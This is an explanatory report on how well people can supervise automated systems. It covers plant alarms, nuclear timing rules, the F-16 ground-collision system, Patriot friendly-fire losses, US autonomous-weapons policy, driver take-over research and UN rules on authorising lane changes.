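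Even that much credit requires that someone always be there to hear the alarm and be able to tell it from the others. The operator needs training and a written instruction for one specific action, which must be physically possible during the emergency. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, used a failure probability of 0.1 in its guide *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) for a simple, well-documented action with clear indications and ten minutes to respond. It gave the range in the literature as 0.1 to 1, where 1 means the operator provides no protection.

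Suppose that a tank would overflow once in ten years if nobody intervened. If the operator fails to intervene one time in ten, it overflows once in a hundred years. The failure probability has to cover the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. If the equipment also fails one time in ten, independently of the operator, the chain works in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. It fails in the other 19%, so the tank overflows about once in 53 years.

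The benefit disappears if the alarm depends on the sensor that failed. When a level sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank and the alarm stays silent. The operator then fails every time, and the overflow rate returns to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a year, or once in ten years. If stuck sensors start only three in ten of the overflows and an independent cause starts the rest, the rate is 0.1 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.037 a year. That is once in 27 years, nearly four times the rate in the first calculation.

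A failure of this kind preceded the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. In *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), British regulators report that a level gauge on a petrol tank had stuck, so the alarms that depended on it never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the flow, but it was inoperable, and the tank overflowed until the petrol vapour ignited.

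An alarm that leaves the operator too little time to act has the same effect as one that never sounds. Suppose an alarm sounds 15 minutes before a tank overflows. The operator takes three minutes to notice it, five to work out what is wrong and five to reach the valve, which takes four minutes to close. The tank overflows two minutes before the valve shuts, even though the operator did everything correctly. An engineer who assumed a 0.1 probability that this operator would fail to prevent the overflow would have made the plant look ten times safer than it is.

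Engineers can't automatically claim another tenfold reduction in risk for adding a second alarm. If both alarms go to the same operator, whatever keeps that person from answering the first may keep them from answering the second. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, advises against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any operator action, however simple it is and however many alarms prompt it.

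### Nuclear plants: no credit for the first half hour

Nuclear safety analysis puts more weight on time. The British regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) call for safety systems to start automatically in faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, and to work without human intervention. The safety analysis of the EPR, a European pressurised-water reactor, assumes that operators take no useful action from the control room until 30 minutes after the first significant information reaches them, and none elsewhere in the plant until an hour after. Operators may act sooner, but the design has to be safe if they don't.

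The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why caution is needed. A relief valve stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Within about five minutes, the operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much water, when it was actually losing water. A rule against counting on early action would not have stopped them, since it only keeps designers from assuming that people's first actions will help.

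The United States relies less on a single fixed time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its guidance on operator actions during fires, NUREG-1852 (2007), asks plants to compare the time available with the time the action takes, to demonstrate the action with plant staff, and to leave a margin for conditions the demonstration did not include. This method suits moving machines better than a fixed half hour, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 50 kilometres. A driver who has looked away from the road typically needs several seconds to take over, so a designer can't count on that driver to prevent a collision two seconds ahead.

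### How the F-16 waits until the last moment

Some machines already act when a person would not have time to respond. Monkhouse describes how anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control override a driver's braking when the car becomes unstable. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further by taking over the flight controls.

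It addresses crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, may be concentrating on a target, or may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot, and one that sounds during normal low flying teaches pilots to ignore it or switch it off. The automatic system therefore works as follows:

1. The computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
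2. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began at once. The recovery is a roll to wings level and a climb at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with the ground ahead, plus a safety margin.
4. As long as the recovery would clear the ground, the pilot keeps control and the system does nothing.
5. When the predicted path reaches the margin, the system flies the recovery.
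6. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can override it throughout.

A simplified calculation shows what the delay achieves. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second descends 100 metres every second. Pulling out at 5 g follows an arc with a radius of about v²/4g, or 1,020 metres, because one of the five g counteracts gravity. The aircraft loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 140 metres, during the pull-out. If we ignore the roll and the safety margin, an automatic recovery can wait until the aircraft is 140 metres above the ground. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react must sound at 340 metres. A pilot who plans to pull out at 250 metres would therefore set off the warning on every dive without ever triggering the automatic recovery.

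The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to impede the pilot, and the third was to avoid collisions. Pilots would lose trust in an automatic recovery system that often interrupted low flying, and would probably disable it. They can tolerate an occasional false alarm, though, since an unnecessary climb rarely hurts anyone.

In 2016 the Air Force released footage of a student pilot losing consciousness over Arizona in a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor called on the radio for the student to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. By 2022 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. The figure comes from the organisations that built and operate the system, and it is a count of saves, not an accident rate. It is still strong evidence, because in several cases the pilot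 was unable to act. An error in its map or position estimate could make the system respond wrongly.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed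 and the system would probably have reclassified it.

The board also named other causes. The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could learn less from others about nearby aircraft. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, US Central Command's investigation found that operators had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile, a target that gives a crew only seconds to object.

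The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and recommended more operator involvement and control. That protocol made the crew's role close to a veto in practice, although according to the British summary, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to launch. Under either description, the crew's decision depended on the machine's classification.

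The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, which is long compared with the time an F-16 has before it hits the ground, but it was still not enough. The crew had little to go on besides the missing identification signal and the radar track that had produced the wrong classification, much like the operator whose alarm relies on the faulty sensor. A longer veto window would have helped only if new information had arrived during it, such as a change in the Tornado's course.

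Allied aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements. If a system wrongly classified even one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. Designers can reasonably set a system to fire by default if they expect heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft, but that setting becomes dangerous when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

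The F-16 system and Patriot both act under severe time pressure, but a mistaken climb by the F-16 uses up a few seconds of flight, while a mistaken Patriot launch can't be undone once the missile reaches the aircraft. The F-16's computer also solves a geometry problem about its own aircraft, whereas Patriot has to judge what a distant object is.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive's central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it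 does not define "appropriate".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human input once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the on-the-loop type, operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse these terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

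For supervised weapons, the directive requires trained operators, realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and an interface that shows which actions the person must perform and which the system will. The weapon must complete its engagement within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intent. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in numbers meant to overwhelm the defence. The exemption covers only the targeting of objects, such as missiles, and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons are still subject to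 the rules on testing and human judgement.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, covers notification of these waivers.

Unlike the rules for chemical and nuclear plants, the directive sets no minimum response time and no limit on how reliable a planner may assume the operator to be. Its standard, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", is demanding only if reviewers ask for evidence that operators can meet it, rather than accepting a stop button as sufficient.

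The rules described here are those of January 2023, and they may have changed already or may change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September 2026.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. Under the draft, weapons would have to include a means of intervention or termination, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, which could give planners a record they now lack of how often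 operators catch errors.

### Human judgement and automatic defence

The law of war is the first reason to keep people in control of lethal force. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both judgements depend on circumstances that a sensor may not capture, such as why people have gathered at a building. A person who makes the decision can also answer for it. Draft UN rules required a human to verify targets chosen by AI until the United States and Russia had that requirement removed at talks in Geneva in September 2026, as UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report on the same talks, quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, who expects weak rules to lead to more civilian casualties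 and less accountability. The draft is only advisory, and delegations are due to meet again in November to decide whether to pursue a treaty.

People can also doubt a machine's output because of information the machine doesn't use. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a malfunction. He found it implausible that an attack would begin with only a handful of missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. According to the Carnegie Council essay, he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas automated systems decide in milliseconds. His case supports giving people time and independent information, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either. It is weak evidence that a veto is useful without them.

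The military case for automatic defence starts with how little time an operator has. A missile that a ship first detects 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in 31 seconds if it flies at 800. If eight of the faster missiles come at once, an operator who approves each interception separately has less than four seconds for each, and the interceptor's flight time reduces that further. If the operator doesn't respond, the ship is left undefended. The moral objection to automatic fire is also weaker when the target really is a missile, because nobody is aboard.

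This argument is strong for local defence, and the directive's exemption broadly follows it. But the two aircraft that Patriot shot down had crews, and the system misidentified them as materiel targets. Limits on where and when a weapon may fire, reliable identification of friendly aircraft, and switching to manual control when few missiles are expected would all reduce that danger.

Some planners want to use speed to justify autonomy in other kinds of attack. Revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a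 human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in attack than in defense, because an attacker, unlike a defender, can often choose when to strike. Even where a person may be too slow to help, the machine may not identify targets well enough to act alone.

Limits on where and when a weapon may fire also need checking once it is in service. In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The survey covered a small share of more than 300 projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to build in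 before a weapon enters service.

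## How well do people supervise machines that are usually right?

People usually supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable, because they get less practice at correcting it and have fewer reasons to keep checking. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents, saying that operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes more capable.

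Supervision can fail in four ways. If a self-steering car is heading for a stationary lorry and doesn't brake, the driver may be reading a message and not see the lorry. The driver may see it but assume that the car will stop, or may realise too late that it won't. Or the driver may suspect in time that something is wrong, but believe the dashboard display, which shows an empty lane. A louder warning could help the driver who is reading, but only if the car has detected the lorry.

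### When the supervisor stops looking

British radar operators in the Second World War missed signals from submarines towards the end of long watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved one step every second. It jumped two steps about 12 times each half hour, and observers had to press a key whenever it did. He reported in 1948 that observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

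These percentages don't transfer directly to driving, because a lorry is large and stays in view longer than a faint, momentary double jump. Drivers also have more to look at than a blank dial.

Having other things to do can make supervision worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, ran two experiments with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. Participants caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In the second experiment, people with only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults. People apparently check a machine less when its reliability is constant and other work competes for their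 attention. This problem can grow when one remote operator watches several vehicles.

Drivers supervising a car's automation are often distracted by a phone or a meal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 volunteers a Volvo for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steered and controlled the speed, but drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than off.

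The researchers divided the volunteers into three groups because the car's software changed during the study. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, all frequent highway drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The researchers could not tell whether the software explained the differences. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, so they may have used it most on easy stretches where they would have been more relaxed anyway.

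Having to steer seems to keep drivers more involved than having to control speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier comparison in which drivers took both hands off the wheel more often with Pilot Assist, which helps with both steering and speed, than when driving manually. Drivers using only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, did not.

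IIHS reports that features that warn or intervene in an emergency reduce the frequency of insurance claims, while neither claims nor field tests show a similar benefit from adding lane centring, which takes over more of the driver's work. These results are averages across many models and may not apply to the newest systems.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking away from the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road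 away from any crosswalk.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but it never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Its software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what Uber had designed its braking to handle. In such cases, the design ruled out emergency braking to soften the impact and relied on the operator to intervene.

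The car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and was roughly 110 metres away when it detected the woman. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 29 metres, so a driver who saw her at the same moment would have had about four seconds to start braking. A person might have seen her somewhat later in the dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

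The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Investigators ruled out fatigue, impairment and unfamiliarity with the system, and described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

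Uber had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, without fully replacing them. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, those systems avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera in the car recorded the operator looking down, but nothing alerted her to watch the road.

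The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It listed the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. One crash can't show how often operators look away, but it shows what can happen when a company relies on an inattentive operator as the last safeguard.

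### Expert drivers who kept watching

Some people keep watching even when they are allowed to look away. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight Dutch driving assessors, experts who train driving examiners. In real traffic jams, the assessors used a simulated level 3 lane-keeping system, which let them do something else until it signalled them to take over.

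A human driver hidden in the front of the car acted as the system. The assessors, who knew the system was simulated, sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel, a live view of the road and a tablet that showed whether the system was active. They thought aloud for an average of 73 minutes. The tablet gave them 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent take-over requests, and they also took control 43 times without a request, sometimes because the system left a large gap or held up other traffic.

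The Dutch assessors were allowed to look away, but with few exceptions, such as one who briefly checked his phone, they kept watching the road. They scanned their mirrors, tried to predict what other drivers would do and looked for the reason behind each request. This counts against the idea that anyone who is allowed to disengage will do so. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, failed to watch despite being required to.

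The study provides less evidence about ordinary drivers. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that most drivers would check their mirrors less often. Thinking aloud may have kept the assessors attentive, and they received a take-over request roughly every seven minutes, so they had little time to get bored. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that a short session can't show whether attention would last through long, uneventful journeys. They used a language model to find themes in the transcripts, then checked the quotations against the recordings. They did not test whether attentive assessors avoided more collisions.

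### Looking at the danger without understanding it

A driver can face the road with both hands on the wheel and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people drive a highly reliable but imperfect automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automated car did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

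These drivers crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and even though they had been told about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The researchers attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectation that the car would respond. The crash rate could be lower on a public road, because a test track may have made the danger feel less real. The result still shows that gaze and hand position are incomplete measures of readiness.

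Drivers also need to know the reason for a request to act. In the Dutch study, requests with no visible cause puzzled assessors. One guessed that the system had reacted to a motorcyclist, and another suspected traffic lights. A driver who doesn't know whether a request signals an obstacle or the end of the mapped road has to look for both.

Drivers also need time to regain full attention after they look up. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving. A driver may take the wheel long before then, without fully understanding the surrounding traffic.

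### Understanding too late

Take-over time is the interval between a request or hazard and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the main statistical review, pooled 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

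The standard deviation measures how much the averages differed between experimental conditions. Individual drivers also varied around each average, so 2.72 seconds is not a normal human limit, and most drivers won't necessarily respond within that time. The review also compared conditions within the same studies, which isolates the effect of a single change more reliably.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
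|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s longer |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | 1.19 s longer, from five or fewer studies |
| Audible instead of purely visual request | 1.41 s shorter, from five or fewer studies |

Drivers take longer to take over from the automation when they have more time to do so, partly because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. The average takeover time across studies was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A slow response may therefore reflect a sensible choice as much as a lack of ability.

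An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, because take-over times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take very long. Suppose that times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Half of drivers would respond within about 2.4 seconds and 95% within 5.5 seconds, but the slowest 1% would need more than 7.7 seconds.

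If the car gives seven seconds' notice to take over, the average driver has more than four seconds to spare, but about 1.6% of drivers respond too late. If each of 100,000 cars made one such request a day, about 1,600 responses a day would be late. The 98.4% success rate would also fall just short of the 99% that ISO 26262 requires for its "simply controllable" class.

The true share of late responses could be higher. Studies usually leave out participants who never respond, and most test each person several times, which makes responses faster after the first test. Almost all the studies used simulators, and few included sleeping or drunk drivers. But at least one on-road study found faster responses than in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to estimate crash rates or to set a generally safe time budget.

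Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied take-overs without time pressure, such as a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until they were prompted to take control. Drivers took longer to take control when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

*‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency. At the simulated 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. Designers therefore shouldn't use emergency experiments to decide how much notice drivers need for a routine handover. Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly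 or brake harshly when there is no emergency. The study's result doesn't mean that every car must give 26 seconds' warning, because the slowest driver may have been able to respond faster in an emergency.

In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a high mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Their take-over times would count as valid even though the take-overs failed.

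In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need to take over, but worsen when that time is unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request far too early may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer, though they say the idea needs further research. It could help slow drivers, but if the system wrongly predicts a quick response, the driver would get too little time.

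### Seeing the problem and trusting the machine anyway

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time.

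The missed events mainly show that students stopped looking at the gauges. The wrong actions are closer to deference to the advice, although some students may have followed it without checking. The experiment can't fully separate inattention from deference, and real supervisors often can't say afterwards which happened. The students also had less training and less to lose than a pilot or a plant operator.

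Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists even though they could examine the X-rays themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had even less independent evidence to check the machine against.

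### Why people stop checking what they approve

Requiring a person to approve each action can't make them think before they answer. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions and one is wrong. Someone who approves everything without looking is right 999 times. If checking an action properly takes three seconds, a careful approver spends 50 minutes to catch the one error, and almost every check seems unnecessary afterward.

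Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention when an agent repeatedly asks for permission. They also warn of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Their evidence on oversight of coding agents includes users' own accounts, so it doesn't reliably show how often approval fails.

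In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those decisions were right, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed dozens of alerts can easily dismiss an important one by mistake.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who does well in a test full of errors can therefore miss many more at work, where errors are rare.

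Some of these misses may be slips of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the extra misses mostly disappeared, which suggests that they had pressed the "no" key too quickly. In later experiments with harder pictures, people still missed targets more often when targets were rare. A chance to cancel may therefore let people correct some hasty approvals, but only while the machine can still safely stop or reverse the action.

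### What training, workload and attention checks can change

Practice can improve supervision. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in one second. Many of the second attempts came soon after the first, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

Training that includes machine faults can teach people to check a machine's advice as well as react to its failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to errors by a decision aid during training for a simulated industrial process. Those participants later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, although the training didn't eliminate complacency. Telling people that a machine can fail seems less effective, as the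 test-track crashes showed.

Rest breaks and periods of manual control can also help people keep detecting problems. Mackworth found that observers' performance did not decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants detected significantly more failures of an automated task after controlling it manually for ten minutes. A factory could rotate its supervisors or have them operate a machine by hand at set times. A driver alone in a car can take breaks, but returning control to the driver on a busy road creates other risks.

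Designers can ask the people who approve actions to make their own judgment before they see the machine's proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants who planned meals with AI advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the advice, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The designs also add a delay, which is more acceptable for a robot waiting at the kerb than for a car changing lanes.

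Keeping the driver physically involved may also help. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching off the automation. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These figures come from a survey, so they don't show whether the drivers steer more or crash less.

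Driver monitoring reliably changes the behavior it measures. In a second month-long study by IIHS and MIT, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car measured attention by the turning force on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, it issued 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough.

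The drivers learned to respond before warnings escalated. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, even though the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%. But in the seconds around the warnings, drivers more often looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things, so the fall in escalations doesn't show that they supervised the car better. The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would be harder to fool with a nudge of the wheel, but it still couldn't detect whether the driver understood the traffic.

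Driver monitoring also has to act quickly. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that one Nissan system gave visual and audible alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged, and pulsed the brakes after about 21 seconds. Seven other systems did not give two types of alert within 15 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres.

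## How does a driver authorise a car's manoeuvres in advance?

A driver can authorise a car's manoeuvres one at a time, use a setting to authorise every manoeuvre of a certain kind, or hand over a whole trip. "Pre-authorisation" is a descriptive term for these designs, not a legal one. UN Regulation 171, the main international rule on driver assistance, doesn't use the term and instead classifies manoeuvres by who starts them and what the driver has to do first.

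The Regulation covers level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible for the car. It comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals. The United States does not apply it, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

### One lane change, started in three ways

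Suppose a car on a motorway catches up with a slower lorry. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the lane change to overtake belongs to one of three classes. In all three, the car may not begin the lane change if it has detected that the driver is disengaged.

In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands the lane change, for example with the indicator stalk, and the car must not have suggested it first. If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane. The driver must also make sure the manoeuvre is legal, because the system only assists and need not ensure that the manoeuvre complies with national traffic rules.

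In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car displays a proposal to overtake a lorry and waits for the driver to confirm it. The car must have a justifiable reason for the proposal and give the driver enough time to answer. If the driver does nothing, the car stays behind the lorry.

In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car announces that it is going to overtake and gives the driver enough notice to react. If the driver does nothing, the car changes lane. The display could show almost the same message in a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, but there the car stays in its lane if the driver does nothing. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver is in the loop for the first two classes and on the loop for the third.

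The driver's task differs between the first two classes, although in both the car needs the driver's consent before it manoeuvres. A driver who commands a lane change has already noticed the reason for it, for example a lorry ahead, and decided to pass, whereas a driver who confirms one may have noticed only the car's message.

The Regulation also limits how much a single confirmation can cover. Several manoeuvres count as one if they follow each other closely and serve one purpose, such as a lane change that leads into a turn at a junction. The car may propose such a series together if the driver can understand the combination. A driver can't confirm every lane change of a journey by accepting the route at the start, because manoeuvres that are well separated along the route count separately. If a car changes lanes throughout a journey based on one earlier permission, those manoeuvres are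 system-initiated.

### Why the car must check again after a confirmation

A confirmation permits the car to change lane but doesn't oblige it to. Under the original text, the car must not start a confirmed manoeuvre unless all of these conditions hold:

- Nothing obstructs the target lane or path.
- The reason for the manoeuvre still exists.
- The car can resume stable control in the target lane afterwards.
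- The car expects to finish before it comes to a standstill, unless it has to stop for safe navigation or to give way.
- The target lane is within the limits in which the system can operate.

If the lorry takes an exit just after the driver confirms, the second condition fails and the car should stay where it is.

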